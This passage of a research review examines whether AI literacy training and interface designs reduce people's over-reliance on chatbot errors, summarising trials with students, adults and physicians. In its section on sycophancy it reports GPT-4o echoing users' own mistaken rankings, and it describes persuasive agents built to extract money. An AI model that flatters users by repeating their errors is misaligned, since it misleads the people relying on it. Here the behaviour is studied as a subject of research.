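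The researchers then repeated the experiment and promised a bonus for accurate estimates. On average, the 245 people with ChatGPT answered 13.3 questions correctly and estimated 17.1, while the 207 without it answered 9.7 correctly and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so ChatGPT raised performance without making self-assessment worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes this gap as widening with AI, but that pattern comes from the first experiment, which used another team's earlier data for comparison.

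Participants in the AI groups completed SNAIL after the problems. Those who rated their technical understanding more highly overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two experiments. This effect is small, since someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated understanding would overestimate their score out of 20 by about 0.8 points more than average. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical application were between 0.05 and 0.14, and only the largest was statistically significant. No part of SNAIL significantly predicted how many problems people solved.

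AI literacy was self-rated, so the finding that more AI-literate people judge their own performance less accurately is mainly about people who believe they understand the technology. A general habit of rating oneself highly could explain the finding, since it would raise both people's estimates of their scores and their literacy ratings. The literacy questionnaire also came last, so people who felt they had done well may have rated their understanding more generously.

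Fernandes and colleagues also recorded people's confidence in each answer. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer by the same person, the person was more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second experiment, people who rated their technical understanding higher were somewhat worse at matching their confidence to whether their answers were correct (a correlation of −0.21), but there was no significant link in the first.

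Tests of knowledge show a different pattern. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared AI literacy with willingness to use AI in seven studies. One study compared 27 countries. In the others, individuals took a multiple-choice test of 25 or 17 questions. The 17-question version had one question for each of Long and Magerko's competencies.

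In one study, 234 students rated how they would use a chatbot for four written assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to submitting its text unchanged. Students who got ten more answers right on the literacy test tended to give ratings about half a point lower. Although 42% of the students failed an attention check, excluding them did not change whether the result was significant. In another study, 401 online workers reported how often they had used various AI tools over six months, and those with lower literacy scores reported more use.

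The link was strongest in a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, who said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do tasks such as planning a date or writing a funny story. Each additional correct answer was associated with a preference 0.1 points closer to the person on a seven-point scale. Converted to correlations, the results of the five studies that compared individuals' overall willingness to use AI range from about −0.07 to −0.32.

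Tully and colleagues attribute this to the sense of magic that AI creates. People who know less about AI are more awed when it does something that seems to require human feeling or humour. They were more willing to use AI even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. But in the last study, with 1,006 people, those with higher scores were more willing to use AI for tasks that don't seem to require human traits. Knowledge about AI thus appears to change which tasks people would give it, although nobody checked whether it did those tasks well.

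*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines reliance on advice most directly. The study asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. It compared their reliance on the advice with their "background" in AI, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most.

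Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people feel they understand AI without showing them its limits. Consistent with this, the later *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias in a sample from the United States Military Academy than in the general public. The researchers credit training in decision-making and in AI, but cadets also differ from the public in age and education, and the academy selected them.

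In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university and classified them by how they rely on AI rather than how much. Strategic users, who limit and critically evaluate AI's contribution, made up 34.3% of the sample, and dependent users made up only 4.5%. The rest were instrumental or dialogic users. Hossain concludes that AI literacy predicts the type of reliance, while beliefs about AI's value predict its intensity.

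This survey measured both literacy and reliance by students' self-report, and one of the two literacy subscales had an alpha of only 0.66. The survey may also undercount dependent users. In interviews for *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, seven of 14 students described handing work to AI with little oversight, but always as something they used to do.

Strategic users in Hossain's survey scored lowest on the outcome questions, which asked what students had achieved by using AI. A student who wrote a good essay mostly alone would therefore get a low score. Hossain rightly treats this as a fault in the measure. It also shows that a literacy scale can appear to predict the wrong thing when the measure of success is poor.

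### Why the findings seem to conflict

The studies use "literacy" for several things and compare it with different outcomes.

| Study | Measure of AI literacy | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Overestimation of one's own score | Slightly greater with higher technical understanding |
| Tully and colleagues | Knowledge test | Willingness to use AI, or reported use | Usually lower with higher scores |
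| Horowitz and Kahn | Knowledge, familiarity and experience | Reliance on advice about aircraft | Excessive at low levels, then levels off |
| Hossain | Self-rating | Self-reported type of reliance | Literacy predicts the type |

Self-ratings and test scores are almost unrelated, so the "more literate" people in Fernandes's experiments may differ from those in Tully's. People who believe they understand AI may overestimate their results, while people who do understand it may be less eager to use it.

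Willingness to use AI is also different from judging it well. Suppose a reluctant user asks a chatbot 100 questions, gets four wrong answers and accepts three. A keen user asks 500, gets 20 wrong answers and accepts five. The keen user catches 75% of the errors, compared with the reluctant user's 25%, but still accepts more wrong answers. Tully's studies concern the number of outputs people ask for, not the share of wrong ones they accept. Most also rely on what people say they would do, which can be misleading. In the research by Yu and colleagues, people with a chatbot at hand used it more often than a separate group said they would.

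Overestimating one's own score is also distinct from over-relying on AI. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Confidence in an answer can lead to under-reliance when the answer is one's own, and to over-reliance when it was copied from ChatGPT.

If knowledge and reliance are related as Horowitz and Kahn describe, a study's result also depends on whom researchers recruit. Suppose people with no background in AI accept 20% of wrong advice, those with a little accept 35%, and those with a lot accept 25%. A study of the first two groups would make literacy look harmful, and a study of the last two would make it look helpful. The correlation across all three groups could be close to zero.

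None of these studies assigned AI literacy at random, so none shows what would happen if someone learned more about AI. In one of Tully's studies, AI literacy correlated at 0.51 with a test of history, biology, geography and literature, so people who know about AI tend to be well informed in general. The link with reported use of AI remained after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, but other differences between people could still explain it. People may also learn about AI because they are already sceptical of it.

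### What a valid test of checking would need

A test of output checking has to include both right and wrong outputs, and the score should separate how well people tell them apart (sensitivity, or d′) from how readily they accept outputs in general (the acceptance threshold). The wrong outputs should be as fluent as the right ones, and some should be detectable only with an outside source.

Candidates told to find mistakes will look much harder than they would at work, so they shouldn't know that the test is about errors. A better test would give them an ordinary job, such as preparing a briefing from ten AI-written summaries, and record which false statements reach the final version and which true statements they removed.

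The test also needs many errors. If a candidate catches seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Catching 28 out of 40 narrows it to about 53% to 83%. At everyday error rates, a test would need far too many outputs to include 40 errors, so test designers would have to add extra errors, as reliance experiments do, and accept that the measured catch rates will be too high.

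Those errors should come from several tasks and subjects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that a person's result in practical tests depends heavily on which tasks they get. If a single task had a reliability of 0.2, a test would need 16 such tasks to reach a reliability of 0.8. An accountant might catch every tax error and miss every medical one, and the average would be a poor guide to how well they check work in either subject. Testing people's subject knowledge without AI would help show whether a low score comes from poor checking habits or from not knowing the field.

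Candidates who use AI during the test create another difficulty. The paper calls an item's "AI floor" the chance of passing it by simply handing in the AI's own answer. The higher the floor, the less the item reveals about the person:

share of information left = 1 − (AI floor ÷ person's chance of passing)

If the AI's answer passes 60% of the time and a candidate passes 80% of the time, only a quarter of the information is left, so the test needs four times as many such items. This can be a serious problem. On the law school problems in Fernandes's first experiment, ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers, slightly more than the people who used it, so their scores mostly reflected what ChatGPT could do.

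Whenever the AI model changes, test designers would need to remeasure the floor, which is the score the AI reaches without human help. In about 700 simulated runs for the paper, a current model working without human help overcame many familiar ways of making a task difficult. A sound test could therefore become mostly a test of the AI within months.

Using AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, takes additional skills. A user may need to limit an agent's access to files, stop it when its plan no longer fits the task, and check that it ran the tests it reported running. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all such skills.

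Even a test that met all these conditions would need to predict what people do afterwards. Researchers could check this by giving the test to a hundred office workers, waiting a few months, and counting the AI errors in the documents those workers had signed off. If high scorers let through at least as many errors as low scorers with similar jobs, the test would not be measuring the judgment that matters at work.

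## Whether teaching people about AI improves their reliance on it

People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in other ways, so only a trial can show what the knowledge itself does. Researchers teach one group about AI, give another group something else to read or watch, and then compare how both groups use the same AI system. The lessons in recent trials range from a four-minute text to a two-hour workshop. Most of these lessons changed how people used AI in some way, but few trials measured whether people got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

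### What a four-minute text changed

A short text is the easiest way to teach people about AI. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites two earlier trials in which such texts improved reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance, and Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Earlier experiments had used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru wanted to know whether a text would also work for ChatGPT.

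Ten of the 72 Estonian schools invited to the study took part, and the analysis covered 36 final-year students. Nineteen students read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

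Each student then worked through eight maths puzzles of a kind set for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students could use that answer or choose another. They believed the study was about motivation, and the instructions didn't tell them to look for errors. Some errors were obvious. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer.

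| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Appropriate reliance rate | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The first two rows are the published averages, and the other three are calculated from them. Students who read the full text accepted 63.2% of right answers and rejected 51.3% of wrong ones. Half the answers were right, so their appropriate reliance rate is the average of the two, 57.2%. Their sensitivity (d′) is z(63.2%) minus z(48.7%), where 48.7% is the share of wrong answers they accepted. These z-scores are 0.34 and −0.03, so d′ is 0.37, about half that of the other group.

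The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant, but the fall in over-reliance was not. The text seems to have made students more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted fewer of both, and most of the extra rejections were of right answers.

Thirty-six students are too few to show whether the text improves reliance on AI. The results are compatible with anything from a 27-percentage-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. The published p-value for over-reliance, 0.236, also appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.47. The drop in sensitivity is just as uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.96 to a rise of 0.25, and even that is too narrow because it treats every decision as independent. A trial would need roughly 250 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting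 a seven-point fall in over-reliance.

Puppart and Aru considered whether reading about ChatGPT's flaws had put students off its answers in general. They rejected this explanation because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance, but their trial could easily have missed such a reduction. If the text had only made students stricter and left their sensitivity at 0.73, over-reliance would have fallen to about 35% with the same rise in rejected right answers. This 21-point drop is within the range that the data allow.

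They also suggest that AI literacy may reduce over-reliance by teaching people to write better prompts, which lead to fewer errors. Their experiment could not have shown this, because students saw fixed screenshots and had no chance to use the prompting tips.

The text did not make students slower to decide either. Those who read the full text took 1.56 minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 1.64 in the other group. Students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Those who read the full text said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, although much of the text was about them, possibly because many already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

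### When extra scepticism helps

Being more sceptical of AI advice can help or hurt a user. *Beyond AI advice* calculates how the best level of scepticism depends on the relative accuracy of the person and the AI. People do better by accepting more advice when the AI is much more accurate than they are, and by rejecting more when it is less accurate. When the two are equally accurate, a neutral threshold is best.

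Suppose the students in the Estonian study kept the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance while using a chatbot that was wrong 4% of the time. Of every 1,000 answers, 40 would be wrong. Students who had read the full text would accept 19 of those 40, and the other students would accept 22. But those who had read it would also reject 354 of the 960 right answers, while the others would reject 184. The text would therefore prevent three accepted errors but lead students to reject 170 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if accepting an error does about 60 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. If the two mistakes did equal harm, the text would improve students' overall results only with a chatbot that was wrong more than 71% of the time.

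These figures are only illustrative, because students would probably not keep the same rates with a chatbot that was nearly always right. They do suggest that general warnings about AI become less worthwhile as AI improves. A warning that suits a system with frequent errors could do net harm a few years later, even if it is still accurate.

Research on media literacy, which has a much longer record of trials, has met the same difficulty. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that warnings about misinformation can lower belief in true items as well as false ones. Suppose a lesson reduces belief in false headlines from 30% to 24% and belief in true headlines from 70% to 64%. The lesson would look successful in a test containing only false headlines, but people's sensitivity to the difference between true and false headlines has barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.06. If 95% of the headlines people see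 are true, then for every 1,000 headlines, the lesson stops them believing 3 false ones and 57 true ones. A trial of AI literacy that includes only wrong outputs would likewise miss a loss of trust in correct ones.

Students who reject a wrong answer must also find the right one. Across both Estonian groups, students met wrong answers 144 times, rejected them 69 times, and then found the right answer in only 22 cases. In the puzzle about the scale, 17 students rejected ChatGPT's answer, but only two of them solved the puzzle themselves. A lesson on AI could at best have persuaded more students to reject the wrong answers, and they would have needed to be better at maths to find the right ones.

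### Practice in questioning a chatbot

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports a trial of a workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 spent two hours learning how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. As a class, they discussed common faults in AI answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

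Two days later, 76 workshop pupils and 40 others worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils. An example would be a prompt that asks why an object floats without saying what it is made of. Pupils had the problems on paper, so they couldn't paste in the whole text.

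Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among pupils who hadn't attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% in the other group. So workshop pupils neither replaced the prompt nor followed it up in about 21 of every 100 cases, compared with 48 for the other pupils, which is a large change in behaviour for two hours of teaching.

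The workshop doesn't seem to have made pupils suspicious of every prompt. Those who took it accepted 74.4% of the complete prompts, compared with 79.2% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also more sensitive to prompt quality, with an average d′ of 0.53 against 0.28, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The workshop also seems to have made pupils better at rewriting prompts. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points out of 20 lower on a problem when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it. Workshop pupils did not score lower when they did this.

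This trial's closest measure of reliance on outputs was a question asking pupils whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Workshop pupils' judgments followed the quality of the prompt more closely than the other pupils' did, which is a good sign because incomplete prompts tended to produce poor answers. But the comparison includes only cases in which pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. Workshop pupils accepted fewer of the incomplete ones, so the two groups were not judging exactly the same set of answers. Neither the workshop nor the test included checking answers against outside sources.

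The workshop group averaged 11.4 out of 20 on the final test, and the other group averaged 10.3. This modest gap is hard to attribute entirely to the workshop, because the school assigned whole classes by timetable, not pupils at random, and one group may have been better at science to begin with. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop also missed the test. Including them would have closed the gap if they had averaged about 7.2. They would have to be a good deal weaker than their classmates to score that low, which is possible but not especially likely.

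Practice doesn't always improve even the skill being practised. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, tested an online module in six secondary classrooms in East Asia, with usable data from 111 students. Students wrote prompts for three situations, such as preparing for a geography quiz or getting help with maths homework. An AI grader gave feedback on the strengths and weaknesses of each prompt, and students could then try again. Its assessments matched those of human graders about 92% of the time.

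Students learned to include more background, such as what they already knew, but it appeared in only 4% of their final prompts for the first situation and 11% for the third. The prompts did not become significantly more relevant, concise or clear in purpose. On a six-question quiz about using AI for learning, the average score was 4.4 both before and after. Yet students' confidence that they knew how to use AI to help them learn rose by about 10%.

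The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes might have come from taking the survey twice or getting used to the website. The quiz was also too easy to measure much progress. Even so, the results show that students could already pick out good prompts in a quiz, but nearly nine in ten still left out the background when they wrote their own. Their increased confidence is not clearly an improvement, because the module did not test whether they would notice a wrong answer.

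### Teaching people not to lead the AI

Users can lead an AI to a wrong answer because language models are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with people even when they are mistaken. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether people could learn to avoid this. They recruited 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. In a series of tasks about surviving hypothetical emergencies, participants ranked a list of items, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version, which the researchers compared with an expert ranking.

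Before any training specific to their group, the AI's advice tended to repeat people's own mistakes. When a person's first ranking scored ten points higher on a 100-point scale, the advice they received scored nearly five points higher, so those who most needed correction got the worst help. Final rankings were also worse when the AI repeated more of a person's mistakes.

Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for clear prompts. The other learned five strategies against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The second group's final rankings improved no more than the first group's. There was also little change, relative to the first group, in how often the AI repeated the second group's mistaken choices.

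The AI did copy them less exactly. After the training, the odds that it put a mistaken item in the same position as the user had were about 74% lower than in the comparison group. The AI might still recommend a useless item, but it was less likely to place it third just because the user had. This improvement is narrow, and part of it may not be real. The group that received the special training started out with unusually close agreement on a related measure, how closely the AI's order of the mistaken items matched the user's, so some of the later drop could be a return to the average.

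Both groups saw the introductory video, so the trial compares two kinds of advice on prompting, not teaching with no teaching. With 60 people, it could also have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Koyuturk and colleagues suspect that some of the copying comes from word repetition rather than agreement. Words that appear in a conversation become more likely to appear again, so a model may repeat an item just because the user mentioned it. If so, asking for criticism won't be enough. A user might do better to ask for a ranking in a fresh conversation before revealing their own, though this trial didn't test that.

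### Lessons about how models work

Many courses begin with how language models work, on the theory that people who understand this will be harder to fool. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) teaches it through LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose whichever of two acceptable answers a scoring system would prefer. A penalty score rises when they choose badly. Players also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

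The researchers recruited 313 American adults and kept 274 after exclusions. They randomly assigned each person to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones.

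People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted than people who had watched the video. If half of the video group gave in, for example, about 37% of the players would have. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower odds. The payments were also simulated, and people knew they would lose no money, although the researchers asked them to behave as if they would.

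Players also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. But people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, and the increase in self-rated literacy didn't account for the game's effect. Other research has also found a weak link between self-ratings and behaviour. If Fan and colleagues had relied on the questionnaire, as many evaluations of AI lessons do, they would have found an improvement that had little to do with how easily people were persuaded.

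The game may have worked because it taught people to recognise persuasion. Alternatively, people may have guessed what the next part of the study was about because they had just spent 15 minutes learning how AI can manipulate them. In that case, the effect might disappear in a conversation a week later, when nothing has put them on guard.

The trial doesn't show whether resistance was the right response, because declining to give to a charity isn't an error. Players were persuaded less often in all three scenarios, including the legitimate ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a general resistance that also blocks helpful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise, but they see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than non-players did ($72 on average against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61).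 Players also rated the hotel agent as more truthful. These results are weak evidence that the game taught people to tell good requests from bad ones, because the payments were imaginary and the averages include only people who were persuaded.

A shorter explanation of how language models work had much less effect. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos of under five minutes. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools for particular tasks, and one presented them as social companions. In a first experiment with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to think language models had more thoughts and feelings. The machine and tool videos made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they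 wanted.

A second experiment tested reliance by having 604 people answer eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, participants read a response from a fictitious AI system. Half of the responses were wrong. Half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones also contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving was completely banned in the area.

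The videos didn't change how much people relied on the AI overall. People agreed with it about 76% of the time without a video and between 74% and 77% of the time with one. But the machine video did make people warier of self-contradictory responses. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all groups, and agreed with consistent responses about as often as everyone else.

Spotting contradictions could not have helped people find the right answer in this experiment, since a self-contradictory response was as likely to be right as a consistent one. It is still a useful habit, and a lesson that encourages it takes only five minutes. Overall, people agreed with 71% of the right responses and 80% of the wrong ones, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory, such as how long food takes to reach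 the stomach, and the responses cited no sources. Understanding that a language model is a machine doesn't give people the knowledge to answer such questions.

### Longer training for professionals

In a Pakistani trial of physicians with AI literacy training, flawed recommendations from ChatGPT lowered the physicians' scores by 14 points after adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Professionals might gain more from training than other people, since they know the subject and have more at stake, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't test this.

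That average understates the effect of the errors, because half of the cases contained none. If the physicians did equally well on those, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Using the recommendations was voluntary. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, and they could also use conventional reference works.

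*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 licensed physicians, also enrolled only participants with AI training. To measure the effect of this training, researchers would have to give the same flawed recommendations to physicians without it.

Employers could run such a comparison cheaply. A company that plans to train 400 employees could randomly assign 200 to take the course in March and the rest to take it in June. In May, it could give everyone the same AI-written summaries, some with errors, as part of a routine assignment. Everyone would still get the training, and the company would learn whether the course had changed anything before paying for the next round.

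### Which features of teaching seem to help

Practice looks more promising than reading. The clearest improvements in behaviour came from the French workshop and LLMimic, both of which had people do activities instead of just reading. But the workshop lasted nearly 30 times as long as the Estonian text took to read, and it involved younger students, a different task and a different measure of success. LLMimic was compared with a video about history, not a plain explanation of the same material. None of these trials compared reading with practice on the same content and the same test, so the advantage of practice is only a reasonable guess.

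More consistently, people improve, if at all, at roughly what they practised. The French pupils practised revising prompts and continuing a conversation, and they did more of both two days later on unfamiliar problems. LLMimic's players studied persuasion and became harder to persuade. Training against sycophancy made the AI copy people less exactly but did not improve their decisions. These results give reason to doubt that a course on how AI works will lead people to check its answers. None of these studies both had people practise looking up an AI's claim in an independent source, as pupils do in the AILit Framework's restaurant exercise, and tested whether they kept doing it. Because that skill is the most directly relevant to whether people accept AI errors, it should be tested in a separate trial.

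Specific warnings probably work better than general ones. Chiang and Yin's text described a condition under which AI does worse, which gave people a reason to doubt some outputs and not others. Puppart and Aru similarly recommend that future lessons cover ChatGPT's strengths and the tasks it does reliably. Suppose a lesson leads the translator to check the answers to 100 of her 1,000 tax questions. If she picks them at random, they will contain about one error, but if she picks the 100 on unusual deductions, they will contain eight. A lesson that names last year's weak spots, however, could be out of date and lead her to check answers that contain few errors.

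This argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Chiang and Yin's experiment used a different kind of AI from today's chatbots, and the Estonian text differed from theirs in many ways besides how specific it was. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive a general warning, a warning about particular kinds of error, or no warning, and then show them those errors mixed in with many right answers. If the specific warning worked as hoped, it would reduce over-reliance on the outputs it described without changing under-reliance on the rest.

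It is harder to judge how long any of these effects last. The French pupils took their test two days after the lesson, while the Estonian students, the players of LLMimic and the viewers of Chen's videos took theirs immediately afterwards. A school that teaches AI literacy in September presumably hopes that pupils will still check answers in June, after months in which the chatbot has usually been right. To test that, researchers would need to give the same pupils new problems at the end of the year, with errors that nobody has mentioned.

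## Whether changing the interface works better than teaching the user

A lesson helps only if people remember it when they need it, whereas a change to the interface can prompt them as they decide whether to accept an answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists several such changes, including disclaimers, extra clicks and removing the word-by-word typing that makes a chatbot seem human. Microsoft's *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI* describes a project to develop and test such changes for generative AI.

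### Explanations and links to sources

Researchers first hoped that explanations would help users spot flaws in an AI's reasoning. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) noted that experiments had so far not shown this. One reason is that explanations take effort to read. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The working for a sum meets that condition, but a long argument about whether tax law allows a deduction usually doesn't.

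Chatbots explain their answers by default, whether or not the answers are right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these explanations affect people's reliance on the answers. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious AI. Half of the responses were wrong. The researchers also varied whether a response included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

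| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The last row is calculated from the published averages. Negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which happened because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between columns are more informative. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, much as extra information did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which few interventions of any kind have done.

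Most people got this benefit without much checking, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. The sources were mostly accurate and relevant, yet most of those who opened one when the AI was wrong still ended up with the wrong answer. Sources that seem to support a wrong answer can do harm, as they did with the dermatology physicians.

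People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). One response, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that put the share at about half. An interface could highlight such contradictions, but only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one, so most errors would not be highlighted.

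### Showing how sure the AI is

Showing users how confident the AI is could help them decide which answers to check. One method uses colour to highlight words that the model generated with low probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested it with 400 people who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, highlighting raised the rate at which people resisted bad advice from 44% to 62%. It also lowered the rate at which they followed good advice from 66% to 52%, though this change was not statistically significant. Part of the problem is that a word can have a low probability just because a synonym would fit equally well, such as "big" for "large", and every word in a false sentence can have a high probability.

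Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared word highlights with a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole response and a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. They asked 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. None of the three displays improved their accuracy, which was 65.7% without any display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

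The displays changed behaviour, but not always for the better. With word highlights, people accepted more right answers (88.1%, up from 82.0%) but also more wrong ones (58.3%, up from 47.2%), so their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed (sensitivity went from 0.99 to 0.97). With the diagram, people opened links on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's estimate of its own reliability instead of checking elsewhere. That would be reasonable if the estimate were accurate, but language models' stated confidence is often high when their answers are wrong.

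Hedging phrases may suit conversation better than confidence scores. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that people don't normally ask a chatbot for a score, and proposes using ordinary hedges instead. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which the first-person "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

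*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of such wording. It measured how well people can judge an answer from the model's language alone. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this internal confidence is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users don't normally see it. The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

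When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence ranked such pairs correctly 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

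A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it, so people understood the phrases. Longer explanations also raised confidence, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

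Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence p with a simple rule:

- "I am not sure" if p is below a lower cut-off
- "I am somewhat sure" if p is between the two cut-offs
- "I am sure" if p is above the upper cut-off

Matched wording brought people's confidence closer to the models' true accuracy and made them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This required changing the system but not teaching the user. If a chatbot hedged on the 100 unusual deductions and sounded sure about the rest, the translator with 1,000 tax questions would know which answers to check. Otherwise, she would have to learn where to check from published tests.

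This approach has two limits. The researchers simulated the matching by keeping only the judgments in which the randomly assigned wording happened to fit the rule, so nobody used a matched system for a whole session. And people's answers to the questions didn't become more accurate. Like the Estonian students, they could doubt an answer without finding a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

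Users may also dislike honest wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research suggesting that people prefer answers that sound certain. A developer may therefore have to accept lower user ratings, or ask the people who rate answers to reward justified doubt.

### Warnings to verify

The simplest change is to add a sentence telling people to check the AI's output. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one group saw a reminder to "verify this information" after every piece of advice. On the logic questions, this group followed good advice 71% of the time and resisted bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 66% and 44% without the reminder. Of the three interventions tested, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice.

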